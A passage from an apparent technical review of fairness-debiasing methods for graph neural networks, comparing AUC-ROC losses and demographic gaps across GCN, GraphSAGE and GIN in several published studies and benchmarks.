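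FairGSE learns a weight for every edge, to spread the total weight more evenly over people and across groups. It had the best AUC-ROC on all three graphs. On Credit, though, its lead over the vanilla GCN was smaller than the standard deviation of the vanilla result, and five rival methods had a smaller ΔSP because they relied on the shortcut to varying degrees. The headline claim of a 39% lower false positive rate than the state of the art comes from a comparison with FairVGNN on Pokec-n (18.5% against 30.4%). FairGP and FairGNN had rates of 19.0% and 19.1% on the same graph.

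The theory behind FairGSE is also flawed. Ye and colleagues state an upper limit on the false positive rate of any classifier trained on the graph's representations. When a graph's weight is spread as evenly as possible, the limit is $r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the share of negative labels. For Credit that would be 18%. But a classifier that approves everyone has a false positive rate of 100% on every graph, so the limit cannot hold for all classifiers. The printed training objective also has a sign error, so minimising it as written would make the spread of weight less even. Ye and colleagues found that a smaller coefficient on the term for evenness worked better, as would be expected if their code had the same error.

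The empirical warning does not depend on that theory, and it applies to results that looked harmless earlier. The formula for the false positive rate reproduces Ye and colleagues' measurements well: it gives 45% for their vanilla GCN, where they report 46.0%, and 41% for FairGSE, where they report 41.5%. Applied to the Credit results of the other two papers, it gives:

| Credit | Accuracy | F1 | ΔSP | Future defaulters cleared (estimate) |
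|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla GCN, *Grad2Fair* | 73.8 | 82.1 | 11.9 | 38% |
| Grad2Fair on GCN | 75.0 | 84.2 | 4.7 | 60% or slightly more |
| Vanilla GIN, *Grad2Fair* | 74.6 | 82.8 | 11.3 | 39% |
| Grad2Fair on GIN | 74.8 | 83.3 | 4.9 | 44% |
| Vanilla GCN, Liu and colleagues | 74.0 | 82.9 | 12.5 | 51% |
| FairMIB on GCN | 78.6 | 87.8 | 0.4 | 93% |

FairMIB's AUC-ROC on Credit was 0.7 points above the vanilla model's, so it did not damage the ranking, but its near-zero gap came with approving about 98% of all cardholders. Grad2Fair with GCN improved accuracy, F1 and ΔSP, apparently in part because it approved more cardholders. With GIN, the share approved barely changed and ΔSP still fell by more than six points, which is better evidence that the method itself narrowed the gap. *Grad2Fair* cites the work on false positives but reports neither false positive rates nor AUC-ROC, so its tables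 don't show how well either model still ranks cardholders.

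## A controlled comparison on GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN

Results from the developers of debiasing methods are hard to combine because each paper uses its own data splits, tuning and metrics. Merchant and Castillo tested several methods on GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN under one procedure and reported AUC-ROC throughout. Averaged over four datasets, NIFTY lowered AUC-ROC by 2.5 to 3.5 points depending on the architecture, PFR-AX by 1.3 to 6.8 points, and the mild version of PostProcess by less than half a point. Merchant and Castillo developed PFR-AX and PostProcess themselves, so this controlled comparison is not independent.

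### Splits, training and tuning

Merchant and Castillo used the German, Credit, Penn94 and Pokec-z datasets. They list Credit's label as "No Default", which confirms that a positive prediction is the favourable one there. They trained each architecture without debiasing, then with Unaware, EDITS, NIFTY, PFR-AX, its variants PFR-A and PFR-X, and both versions of PostProcess. They left out FairGNN, partly because it uses one GNN to estimate the groups before it can debias another. The comparison therefore includes no method that trains an adversary alongside the classifier.

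Merchant and Castillo objected that the splits used for NIFTY and EDITS do not include all nodes, so they drew new ones. Their splits are random but stratified, so the training, validation and test sets have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. On German, Credit and Pokec-z, 60% of people went into training and 20% each into validation and testing. On Penn94, 20% was enough for training, which left 60% for testing.

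Merchant and Castillo trained each model for a fixed number of epochs, between 500 and 2,000, then tested the final version and averaged five runs. NIFTY's developers had tested the version from the epoch with the best validation score. According to Merchant and Castillo, testing the final version and using new splits are a key reason their scores differ so much from published ones.

The vanilla models' gaps differ most from those in other studies, and they were so small that the debiasing methods had little to correct. With GCN on German, ΔSP was 5.2 points, compared with 34 to 42 points in the studies by Agarwal, Qian, Liu and their colleagues. On Credit it was 2.5 points, compared with 12 to 15 in other studies. On Pokec-z, every architecture had a gap of less than one point.

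For each method and architecture, Merchant and Castillo searched for the settings with the highest AUC-ROC, while aiming for smaller gaps than the vanilla model's. They combined a manual grid search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Selecting for AUC-ROC favours light debiasing. If one value of λ in NIFTY narrows ΔSP slightly and another nearly closes it but lowers AUC-ROC by two more points, the search selects the first. Stronger debiasing would probably have lowered AUC-ROC by more than in the results below.

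PostProcess needed no retraining. Merchant and Castillo took the vanilla models with the highest accuracy, tried several values of γ, and averaged the results for each run over 20 random selections of people whose predictions were flipped. They could choose γ using ΔSP on the test set without an unfair advantage, because ΔSP depends only on predictions and group membership. A bank could do the same with real applicants before it knew who would repay.

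### Average AUC change by architecture

The table gives the mean AUC change, in points, over the four datasets, calculated from Merchant and Castillo's results. EDITS ran out of memory on Pokec-z, so its means cover the other three datasets.

| Method | GCN | GraphSAGE | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | −0.9 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| EDITS | +0.4 | +0.9 | −2.6 |
| PFR-AX | −3.9 | −1.3 | −6.8 |
| PFR-A (edges only) | −3.9 | −3.7 | −4.8 |
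| PFR-X (attributes only) | −0.6 | −0.7 | −6.8 |
| NIFTY | −2.5 | −3.1 | −3.5 |
| PostProcess+ | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| PostProcess− | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.45 |

GIN lost the most AUC-ROC under every debiasing method. Across the 31 results for each architecture, the mean change in AUC-ROC was −1.6 points for GCN, −1.2 for GraphSAGE and −3.4 for GIN. Debiasing raised AUC-ROC in ten cases each for GCN and GraphSAGE, but in only one for GIN, by 0.3 points.

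PFR accounts for much of the difference. On Penn94, PFR-X raised AUC-ROC by 3.5 points with GCN and lowered it by 9.5 with GIN. Unless tuning chose very different PFR settings for the two models, the transformed attributes still contained the signal and GIN did not use it. PFR-X lowered GIN's AUC-ROC by about nine points on three of the four datasets without changing any edges. Those losses therefore can't come from PFR's rebuilding of the graph, although that could affect GIN, whose sums depend on how many neighbours a person has. Without the three versions of PFR, GIN's mean loss is 1.7 points, still about twice that of GCN or GraphSAGE.

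The choice of ranking variable may explain why PFR-AX lost more points on Pokec-z than on Credit. On Pokec-z, the ranking variable was spoken language, which has no natural order, and PFR-AX lost between 5.0 and 8.6 points. On Credit, the ranking variable was the highest bill, and PFR-AX gained slightly with GCN and GraphSAGE but lost 2.3 points with GIN.

### Each loss beside the change in both gaps

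Each cell in the next table shows the AUC change in points, followed in brackets by the changes in ΔSP and ΔEO in percentage points. A plus sign in the brackets means the gap widened.

| Method | Architecture | German | Credit | Penn94 | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | GCN | +0.1 (−2.3, +0.4) | −3.9 (+3.7, +3.2) | +0.4 (−0.1, +0.4) | 0.0 (−0.2, −0.2) |
| Unaware | GraphSAGE | −0.3 (+0.6, −0.2) | +0.2 (−0.6, −0.5) | +0.3 (+0.1, +0.3) | +0.2 (−0.5, −0.5) |
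| Unaware | GIN | −0.2 (−7.1, +2.1) | −2.6 (−1.3, −0.2) | −1.1 (−0.5, −0.6) | −0.2 (−0.3, −0.3) |
| EDITS | GCN | +0.8 (−1.5, +1.0) | −1.6 (−0.4, −0.4) | +1.9 (+0.4, +0.3) | out of memory |
| EDITS | GraphSAGE | +0.3 (+0.1, −0.4) | +0.7 (−0.6, −0.5) | +1.6 (+1.3, +1.7) | out of memory |
| EDITS | GIN | −3.4 (−3.0, +0.7) | −3.2 (−1.2, 0.0) | −1.3 (−0.1, +0.9) | out of memory |
| PFR-AX | GCN | −4.9 (−1.3, +0.9) | +0.7 (−1.2, −0.6) | −2.7 (−0.4, +2.6) | −8.6 (0.0, 0.0) |
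| PFR-AX | GraphSAGE | +2.0 (−1.7, +0.4) | +1.0 (−1.8, +0.2) | −3.1 (+1.0, −1.6) | −5.0 (−0.5, −0.4) |
| PFR-AX | GIN | −11.9 (−6.0, +2.3) | −2.3 (−0.4, −0.1) | −5.8 (−0.4, 0.0) | −7.1 (+0.3, +1.5) |
| NIFTY | GCN | −2.9 (−3.0, +1.8) | −0.5 (+1.1, −0.7) | +1.0 (−0.8, +0.4) | −7.4 (+0.2, +0.1) |
| NIFTY | GraphSAGE | −3.5 (−0.5, −0.9) | −1.1 (−0.4, +0.2) | −5.6 (−1.8, −1.7) | −2.2 (−0.5, −0.5) |
| NIFTY | GIN | −5.5 (−6.5, +1.1) | −2.3 (+1.3, 0.0) | −2.0 (−0.7, −0.4) | −4.3 (−0.3, −0.3) |
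| PostProcess+ | GCN | −1.7 (−4.1, +2.4) | −0.7 (−1.1, +0.6) | −0.3 (+1.0, +0.4) | −0.1 (+0.1, 0.0) |
| PostProcess+ | GraphSAGE | −0.8 (−3.5, −2.5) | −1.2 (−4.3, 0.0) | −0.6 (+1.4, +0.8) | −0.1 (+0.2, +0.1) |
| PostProcess+ | GIN | −2.9 (−5.7, 0.0) | −0.4 (−1.8, −0.1) | −0.5 (+1.6, −1.2) | 0.0 (+0.1, 0.0) |
| PostProcess− | GCN | −0.5 (−1.9, +1.0) | −0.2 (−0.6, +0.1) | −0.1 (+0.5, +0.2) | 0.0 (0.0, 0.0) |
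| PostProcess− | GraphSAGE | −0.3 (−1.6, −1.4) | −0.6 (−2.2, −0.4) | −0.3 (+0.7, +0.4) | 0.0 (+0.1, 0.0) |
| PostProcess− | GIN | −1.3 (−2.5, −0.5) | −0.2 (−0.9, −0.3) | −0.3 (+0.8, −0.6) | 0.0 (0.0, 0.0) |

Although the tuning aimed for smaller gaps, ΔSP widened in 21 of these 69 results and ΔEO in 38, including changes too small to show after rounding. With GCN on German, all six methods narrowed ΔSP and widened ΔEO. Merchant and Castillo attribute such mismatches partly to a theorem that the two criteria cannot both be optimised. But both gaps can be zero at once, as when a lender approves everyone. A simpler explanation is that ΔSP includes people whose true label is negative and ΔEO does not, so the two gaps can move in opposite directions.

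Debiasing narrowed both gaps without lowering AUC-ROC in only five results: PFR-AX with GCN on Credit, EDITS and Unaware with GraphSAGE on Credit, and Unaware with GCN and GraphSAGE on Pokec-z. PFR-X, which is not in the table, did better than any of these with GCN on Credit, where it raised AUC-ROC by 1.5 points and reduced ΔSP from 2.5 to 0.3 points and ΔEO from 1.3 to 0.4. Eleven results showed no gain on any of the three measures and a loss on at least one.

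Unaware with GCN on Credit is one of those eleven. Deleting the age column lowered AUC-ROC by 3.9 points and raised ΔSP from 2.5 to 6.2 points. Age is unlikely to have contained that much unique information, because GraphSAGE did slightly better without it. Poor settings or an unstable training run are more plausible explanations.

The trade-off between AUC-ROC and fairness was worst on Pokec-z. PFR-AX with GCN lowered AUC-ROC by 8.6 points and ΔSP only from 0.53 to 0.50. NIFTY lowered AUC-ROC by 7.4 points and slightly widened both fairness gaps. A developer who checked the vanilla model first would have had no reason to use either method.

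PostProcess lost little AUC-ROC on Penn94 but increased ΔSP with all three architectures, probably because the protected group already received positive predictions more often. With GraphSAGE, the strong version raised ΔSP from 3.8 to 5.2 points. On Pokec-z with GCN and GIN, the mild version has exactly the same AUC-ROC, ΔSP and ΔEO as the vanilla model, so it evidently changed nothing. These two zero losses lower its average loss. Without Pokec-z, its mean loss with GIN is 0.6 points.

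Merchant and Castillo warn against using PostProcess on these two graphs. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a similar problem outside graph learning with ThresholdOptimizer, which adjusts the cut-off separately for each group. In an agricultural application, the gap in positive predictions widened from 0.9 to 3.1 points. The adjustment was counterproductive in three of the four cases where the initial gap was below five points. Ten of Merchant and Castillo's twelve vanilla models had a ΔSP below five points, and PostProcess+ widened it in six of those ten.

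### Claims that do not match the results

The largest discrepancy concerns EDITS, which Merchant and Castillo describe as "causing large reductions in accuracy for relatively small gains in disparity". With GCN and GraphSAGE, EDITS raised AUC-ROC in five of six results and lowered it by 1.6 points in the other. The description fits GIN better, since EDITS lowered AUC-ROC by between 1.3 and 3.4 points with that model, but PFR-AX still lowered it more on average. Merchant and Castillo are right that the gains in disparity were small, since EDITS narrowed ΔSP by more than two points only once.

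Merchant and Castillo also write that PFR-AX and PostProcess− reduced ΔSP on German by up to 70% and 80%, with AUC-ROC falling by less than 5% and 1%. These are percentages of the vanilla values, so a 5% fall from 0.70 is 3.5 points. The relative changes on German were:

| Method | GCN: ΔSP, AUC-ROC | GraphSAGE: ΔSP, AUC-ROC | GIN: ΔSP, AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFR-AX | −25%, −7.1% | −38%, +2.9% | −70%, −16.8% |
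| PostProcess− | −37%, −0.7% | −36%, −0.4% | −30%, −1.8% |
| PostProcess+ | −79%, −2.5% | −78%, −1.2% | −66%, −4.1% |
| NIFTY | −58%, −4.2% | −11%, −5.1% | −75%, −7.8% |

PFR-AX reached a 70% reduction in ΔSP only with GIN, where AUC-ROC fell from 0.709 to 0.590. With GraphSAGE, it kept AUC-ROC up but narrowed ΔSP by only 38%. PostProcess+ achieved the 80% reduction and lost 1.2% to 2.5% of AUC-ROC in the matching results. PostProcess− could not have reached 80% because, by definition, it stops halfway between the vanilla gap and the smallest gap that PostProcess can produce.

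The figures for NIFTY with GCN match those in Merchant and Castillo's text, but they do not support the claim that PFR-AX offered a better trade-off on German with every architecture. NIFTY had a higher AUC-ROC and a smaller ΔSP than PFR-AX with both GCN and GIN. PFR-AX was clearly better only with GraphSAGE, and even there NIFTY had the smaller ΔEO.

Merchant and Castillo also conclude that PFR-A and PFR-X are more effective than PFR-AX on Penn94 and Pokec-z. On Penn94, however, PFR-A lost 7.1 to 10.6 points of AUC-ROC, and it lost more than PFR-AX did with every architecture.

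Merchant and Castillo's plots make the performance losses look smaller than the full results do. The plots cover only GCN and GraphSAGE, and they omit any method that lost more than 5% of the vanilla AUC-ROC. This rule excludes seven of the 46 debiased results: three for PFR-AX, three for NIFTY, and Unaware with GCN on Credit, where deleting age did the most harm. Merchant and Castillo state the rule and report the omitted numbers in an appendix.

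Another slip allows an estimate of how many people the vanilla models rejected. Merchant and Castillo write that changing γ by 1% on Credit flips the predictions of seven people, which would require 700 rejected people in the protected group. But they call this group the minority, and the test set would include only about 540 people from the smaller age group. Elsewhere they equate a γ of 0.1 with 1%, so seven people per step of 0.1 is more plausible. The vanilla models would then have rejected about 70 of the 540, or 13%, although 27% of this age group defaulted. If so, the small vanilla gaps on Credit may partly reflect models that approved most people, as with several of the debiased models that Ye and colleagues tested.

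These gaps depend on very few people. Changing the prediction for one person in the smaller age group shifts ΔSP on Credit by about 0.2 points, so the vanilla GCN's gap corresponds to 13 or 14 people. The German test set has 200 clients, about 62 of them women, and changing the prediction for one woman shifts ΔSP by 1.6 points. The 70% reduction by PFR-AX with GIN therefore corresponds to roughly four women. The results come without standard deviations, so readers cannot tell whether differences this small exceed the noise between runs. Merchant and Castillo released their code and data as *arpitdm/gnn_accuracy_fairness_tradeoff* (2023), so others can repeat the runs and measure that noise.

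### Vanilla models compared

Before any debiasing, GraphSAGE had the highest mean AUC-ROC, at 0.773, compared with 0.737 for GIN and 0.717 for GCN. Most of its lead came from the two social networks. On Pokec-z it reached 0.828, while GCN and GIN stayed near 0.70. The choice of architecture affected AUC-ROC more on this graph than any debiasing method did. Even with PFR-AX, GraphSAGE reached 0.778, well above GCN and GIN without debiasing.

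Merchant and Castillo conclude that GraphSAGE has wider gaps than GCN, and that GIN has narrower ones. For ΔSP, this holds on every dataset except German, one of the four, where the gap is 5.2 points for GCN, 4.5 for GraphSAGE and 8.6 for GIN. For ΔEO, GIN has a narrower gap than GCN on only two datasets. The GraphSAGE result conflicts with the earlier experiments on artificial graphs, where similar designs had narrower gaps. GraphSAGE's separate channel may have preserved clues to the group in people's own attributes.

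### Newer tests on the same architectures

*One Fits All* (2024), a newer study, covers all three architectures and reports AUC-ROC. It introduces FairINV, one of the methods Ye and colleagues later tested on Credit. FairINV does not require group labels. It first searches three times for a division of people into two groups between which a vanilla model's performance differs as much as possible. It then trains a new model to have a low average error and similar errors across the groups it found.

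The paper compares FairINV with NIFTY, FairGNN and FairVGNN on German, Bail and both Pokec graphs, and reports means and standard deviations over five runs. Like Merchant and Castillo's study, it comes from the developers of one of the methods. Its controls are weaker, because the rival methods ran with their own developers' recommended settings, while FairINV had separate settings for each dataset. GraphSAGE also had two layers and the other architectures only one. These are the AUC changes in points:

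| Method | Architecture | German | Bail | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIFTY | GCN | +1.9 | −7.5 | −4.8 | −4.4 |
| NIFTY | GraphSAGE | −6.0 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −3.7 |
| NIFTY | GIN | −5.2 | +3.8 | −2.5 | −1.9 |
| FairGNN | GCN | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| FairGNN | GraphSAGE | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| FairGNN | GIN | +0.9 | +8.3 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| FairINV | GCN | +3.2 | +1.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
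| FairINV | GraphSAGE | −0.8 | +1.1 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| FairINV | GIN | −1.8 | +10.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The large gains with GIN on Bail come from a weak starting point. The vanilla GIN had an AUC-ROC of 75.7 with a standard deviation of 7.8, while the vanilla GCN reached 87.1 and GraphSAGE 90.8. FairINV brought GIN up to 86.0, still below the vanilla GCN and GraphSAGE.

NIFTY is the only method that both studies tested on all three architectures. In *One Fits All*, its mean loss was 3.7 points with GCN, 2.7 with GraphSAGE and 1.5 with GIN, the reverse of the order in Merchant and Castillo's results. Without Bail, where the GIN baseline was unstable, the losses are 2.5, 3.8 and 3.2. Together, the studies support a typical loss of a few points for NIFTY, but not that GIN always loses most. NIFTY also widened ΔSP in five of the twelve results in *One Fits All*. With GraphSAGE on Pokec-n, ΔSP rose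 from 1.0 to 6.7 points while AUC-ROC fell by 3.7.

FairGNN and FairINV changed AUC-ROC by less than one point on the two Pokec graphs with every architecture. However, a small loss in performance does not show that debiasing worked. On German, FairGNN slightly raised AUC-ROC with GraphSAGE and GIN but left ΔSP at 27.5 and 15.6 points, marginally above the vanilla values. FairINV reduced ΔSP on German to about one point or less with all three architectures, but it may have done so largely by approving nearly every client, since its F1 of 82.4% to 82.6% is almost the same as a model would get by approving everyone.

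Other recent comparisons are less suitable for this question. *Grad2Fair* and *GRAPHGINI* (2024) test GCN and GIN but not GraphSAGE. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* and *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs* (2025) include GraphSAGE but not GIN. Yang and colleagues applied FairSIN to all three architectures, and Wo and colleagues did the same with Fair-ICD but did not report AUC-ROC. *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025) uses all three only as vanilla models, without repeating the debiasing methods on each.

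Sasaki, who also left out GIN, estimated how much of the variation in AUC-ROC came from the architecture, the debiasing method and the early-stopping rule. The architecture accounted for 52% on Credit and Bail, slightly more than the debiasing method. Its share was 18% on the Pokec graphs and 13% on the three knowledge graphs. Sasaki appears to have swapped the AUC-ROC and F1 figures in another table. If they were swapped here too, the shares for the Pokec and knowledge graphs are 22% and 31%. At least on Credit and Bail, the performance loss measured on one architecture poorly predicts the loss on another.

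### A second test of PFR-AX and PostProcess

Another group has since tested Merchant and Castillo's two methods, but only with GCN. *Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing* (2024), which introduces DAB-GNN, includes them among its baselines, tunes each method by grid search, and uses five seeds. The changes below are relative to the paper's three-layer vanilla GCN. PostProcess probably started from that model, since it matches the model exactly on NBA.

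| Dataset | PFR-AX: AUC change | PFR-AX: ΔSP | PostProcess: AUC change | PostProcess: ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | +9.9 | 32.8 → 4.0 | 0.0 | 32.8 → 32.8 |
| Bail | +2.6 | 8.1 → 6.1 | −3.6 | 8.1 → 1.4 |
| Credit | −6.5 | 12.2 → 19.2 | −3.3 | 12.2 → 1.4 |
| Pokec-n | out of memory | out of memory | +1.0 | 17.2 → 15.0 |
| Pokec-z | out of memory | out of memory | −0.8 | 10.9 → 12.2 |

PostProcess nearly closed the gap on Bail and Credit, but it lost more than three points of AUC-ROC on each. In Merchant and Castillo's test on Credit with GCN, even the strong version lost only 0.7 points. The vanilla gap there was 2.5 points, so PostProcess had far fewer predictions to flip. Its average loss in their study is low partly because the models were already close to parity.

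The two studies report opposite results for PFR-AX with GCN on Credit. Merchant and Castillo found that it raised AUC-ROC and narrowed both gaps. In the later test, it lost 6.5 points, ΔSP widened by seven points, and ΔEO rose from 10.0 to 22.7. The studies used different versions of Credit and also differed in their splits, vanilla models and tuning. PFR-AX also depends on a ranking variable that the user has to choose.

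## Independent benchmarks of many methods

Conflicts like the one over PFR-AX on Credit are hard to resolve when every study has its own set-up. Running many methods through one procedure removes some of these differences. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten methods on seven graphs. Sasaki tested seven methods and a vanilla baseline on nine graphs. The two benchmarks share two methods and four datasets. In five of the eight combinations, debiasing raised AUC-ROC in one benchmark and lowered it in the other.

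The first benchmark is only partly independent, because its first author, Yushun Dong, also led the work on the methods EDITS and REDRESS and co-authored FairVGNN and GUIDE. Sasaki developed none of the methods in the second benchmark.

### Ten methods on seven graphs

Five of the ten methods debias a GNN to narrow gaps between groups: FairGNN, NIFTY, EDITS, FairVGNN and FairEdit, which adds and removes edges. FairWalk and CrossWalk modify DeepWalk, so they use the edges but not the attributes. The other three pursue individual fairness, covered in a separate section below. Dong and colleagues used GCN unless a method required something else, ran the developers' own code for each method and averaged three runs. To the usual datasets they added AMiner-S and AMiner-L, two networks of researchers linked by co-authorship. The task is to predict each researcher's main field, and researchers are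 grouped by their institution's continent.

The results below come from the preprint. The final version appeared at KDD 2025 as *Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*. Each cell shows AUC-ROC and, in brackets, ΔSP in percentage points. A dash means the method ran out of memory.

| Method | German | Credit | Bail | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | AMiner-S | AMiner-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 67.4 (32.4) | 62.6 (20.6) | 84.6 (8.5) | 64.2 (10.4) | 67.1 (14.7) | 82.0 (7.3) | 86.8 (6.8) |
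| FairGNN | 52.9 (14.2) | 56.7 (2.5) | 92.9 (7.5) | 69.5 (2.1) | 68.5 (8.1) | 86.2 (5.4) | – |
| NIFTY | 62.9 (0.3) | 61.9 (12.5) | 85.6 (7.9) | 62.6 (2.5) | 66.8 (2.4) | 79.3 (3.3) | 86.6 (5.9) |
| EDITS | 60.0 (0.2) | 61.1 (10.7) | 92.3 (7.4) | – | – | – | – |
| FairVGNN | 65.5 (3.1) | 68.8 (9.9) | 84.7 (6.5) | 71.2 (6.3) | 70.1 (5.3) | – | – |
| FairEdit | 56.3 (3.2) | 62.5 (2.0) | 82.0 (7.4) | – | – | – | – |

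All 24 debiased results have a smaller ΔSP than the vanilla model. Averaged over the graphs on which each method ran, AUC changed by +2.9 points for FairVGNN, −0.2 for FairGNN, −0.4 for EDITS, −1.3 for NIFTY and −4.6 for FairEdit. The changes varied widely between graphs. For example, FairGNN lost 14.5 points on German and gained 8.3 on Bail.

On German, FairGNN's AUC-ROC fell almost to chance, although its accuracy rose slightly, from 66.9% to 67.3%. A small ΔSP did not require this loss, because the other four methods all had a higher AUC-ROC and a smaller ΔSP than FairGNN.

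A smaller ΔSP did not always mean that the model worked equally well for both groups. Dong and colleagues also measured the difference in predictive performance between groups, which grew from 2.9 to 17.1 points with FairVGNN on the German dataset.

The way they chose settings may have affected the losses in predictive performance. They ran a grid search for every method and kept the settings with the lowest validation loss, without saying whether that loss included the debiasing terms. If it did, the search could favour strong debiasing even if predictions got no better. For instance, when NIFTY's agreement term is smaller than its classification term, raising λ lowers the total loss.

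Some of the smallest gaps are also doubtful. For EDITS on German, the benchmark gives an average gap of 0.18 points with a standard deviation of 1.78. A gap can't be negative, so three runs with that average can have a standard deviation of at most 0.31, with one run at 0.54 and two at zero. FairGNN on Credit has the same problem, as do four results for FairWalk and CrossWalk. Perhaps the calculation averaged signed differences, so that a run favouring men cancelled out a run favouring women. A typical run would then have a wider gap than the table shows.

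FairGNN's accuracy on Credit looks wrong too. A mean of 79.9% with a standard deviation of 14.1 points requires at least one run above 88%, about ten points higher than other results on this dataset.

### Free fairness or a weak vanilla model

In ten of the 24 results, AUC-ROC rose while ΔSP fell. The biggest gains came on Bail, where FairGNN added 8.3 points and EDITS added 7.7. Dong and colleagues conclude from their average rankings that improving fairness does not necessarily harm performance.

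Debiasing could improve a ranking, since an adversary or a reduced set of attributes may stop a network from fitting noise in its training data. But the same gain would also appear if the vanilla GCN had trained badly and the debiasing methods, which came with their own code, had trained well.

The results on Bail favour the second explanation. DeepWalk, which uses only the graph's edges, reached an AUC-ROC of 87.2, while the vanilla GCN, which used both the edges and the node attributes, reached only 84.6. A well-trained GCN should not do worse than a method with less information. DeepWalk also beat the GCN on Pokec-z, by 2.3 points.

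Other studies did not find the gain either. On Bail, FairGNN's AUC was 0.1 points higher than a vanilla GCN's in *One Fits All*, the same in Liu and colleagues' test and 0.1 points lower in Sasaki's. In *Fair Graph Neural Network with Supervised Contrastive Regularization* (2024), the vanilla GCN scored 93.7 and FairGNN 94.9. EDITS lost 1.3 points in that paper and 1.0 in Liu and colleagues' test. FairVGNN's gain of 6.2 points on Credit was just as hard to reproduce. Liu and colleagues found a loss of 1.5 points, and Ye and colleagues found a loss of 3.3.

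FairGNN probably reduces AUC-ROC little on Bail, since it scored about as well there as good vanilla models do elsewhere, but its eight-point gain reflects a weak baseline more than the debiasing. Running FairGNN's code with α and β set to zero would separate the two explanations, because that network would differ from FairGNN only in the debiasing, but the benchmark doesn't include this run. The benchmark also understates any losses from debiasing where the vanilla model was weak.

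### Individual fairness

Group gaps don't show whether two similar people receive similar predictions. Individual fairness requires that they do. One measure of how far a model falls short is

$$B = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \|\hat y_i - \hat y_j\|\; S_{ij}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of persons $i$ and $j$ and $\hat y_i$ is the vector of predicted probabilities for person $i$. The sum grows when similar people get different predictions. InFoRM adds a penalty of this kind to the training loss. REDRESS works with rankings: if Ben is the person most similar to Ana in the data, his prediction should also be the closest to hers. GUIDE aims to give each group the same level of individual fairness.

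InFoRM, REDRESS and GUIDE all usually lowered AUC-ROC, with mean changes of −6.4, −4.8 and −4.7 points respectively. InFoRM looks worst mainly because it also ran on both AMiner graphs, where it lost 12 and 14 points. On the five graphs that all three methods completed, the mean changes were −3.6 points for InFoRM, −4.8 for REDRESS and −3.9 for GUIDE. AUC-ROC rose only on Credit, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, which is less than the vanilla model's standard deviation of 4.9 points on that dataset. The debiased models mostly varied by four to seven points between runs, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

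InFoRM reduced $B$ on Bail from 12 million to 4,700, but shrinking all differences between predictions by the same factor also lowers $B$, without changing who ranks above whom. A model that gives everyone the same prediction has a $B$ of zero.

Individual fairness methods did not reliably reduce disparities between groups. ΔSP rose in seven of the 18 results, and with REDRESS on Pokec-n it went from 14.3 to 23.8 points. Treating similar people alike does little to equalise groups' positive prediction rates if members of different groups rarely count as similar.

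### Four architectures and three early-stopping rules

Sasaki varied the architecture and the early-stopping rule as well as the method. The architectures were GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and H2GCN, which was designed for graphs where neighbours often differ and, like GraphSAGE, keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours'. One stopping rule kept the epoch with the best validation accuracy, another the one with the best F1. The mixed rule maximised

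$$\text{accuracy} + F_1 - \tfrac12\,(\Delta_{SP} + \Delta_{EO})$$

With eight methods, including vanilla, this makes 96 combinations for each graph. Each result is the average of five runs on different splits, with 60% of people used for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

The methods included FairGB, which rebalances the groups during training, and BIND, which removes the training nodes that contribute most to biased predictions. BIND finished within 24 hours only on the two small Pokec samples, and FairGB ran out of memory on the five largest graphs. Sasaki left out EDITS and FairVGNN on the grounds that FairSIN outperforms them.

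Sasaki trained GraphSAGE but reports no separate results for it. The paper gives full results only for GCN with the accuracy rule and H2GCN with the mixed rule. In both tables the AUC-ROC and F1 labels appear to be swapped. The vanilla GCN's "AUC" is 87.5 on Credit and 80.1 on Wikidata, close to the F1 of a classifier that predicts positive for everyone (87.6% and 80.1%). The figures below correct for this.

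Each cell shows the change in AUC, in points, relative to the vanilla GCN, with the change in ΔSP in brackets. A plus sign in the brackets means the gap widened.

| Graph | Vanilla AUC-ROC (ΔSP) | FairGNN | NIFTY | FairSIN | Undersampling | FairDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 65.4 (3.8) | −0.8 (+0.2) | +2.7 (+0.9) | +3.9 (+1.0) | +1.1 (−1.6) | −12.5 (−2.4) |
| Bail | 95.1 (8.3) | −0.1 (−1.0) | −0.9 (+0.5) | −0.8 (+1.1) | −4.7 (+1.6) | −0.5 (−0.7) |
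| Pokec-n, small | 67.6 (7.9) | +1.2 (−3.4) | +1.6 (+1.5) | +2.7 (+0.1) | +1.0 (−4.2) | −3.3 (−0.1) |
| Pokec-z, small | 73.6 (7.1) | −0.6 (−4.1) | +0.1 (0.0) | −0.3 (−0.6) | −1.7 (−5.4) | −0.9 (+3.5) |
| Pokec-n, large | 94.7 (2.6) | −5.3 (+0.3) | −0.1 (+1.3) | −0.9 (+0.6) | −0.5 (+0.2) | −11.0 (−1.0) |
| Pokec-z, large | 95.4 (6.3) | −2.3 (+0.4) | −0.1 (+0.1) | −0.3 (−0.1) | −0.8 (−1.9) | −0.2 (+3.5) |
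| YAGO | 72.9 (24.4) | −2.2 (−5.7) | +1.6 (−1.3) | +1.0 (−2.3) | 0.0 (−0.8) | −11.9 (−11.9) |
| DBpedia | 54.3 (10.0) | +5.6 (+3.9) | +7.5 (+4.7) | +8.9 (+8.0) | +3.1 (+1.9) | +2.9 (−2.9) |
| Wikidata | 59.6 (2.0) | −2.6 (−1.8) | +0.6 (+3.4) | +9.5 (+19.1) | +8.8 (+17.5) | −0.2 (0.0) |

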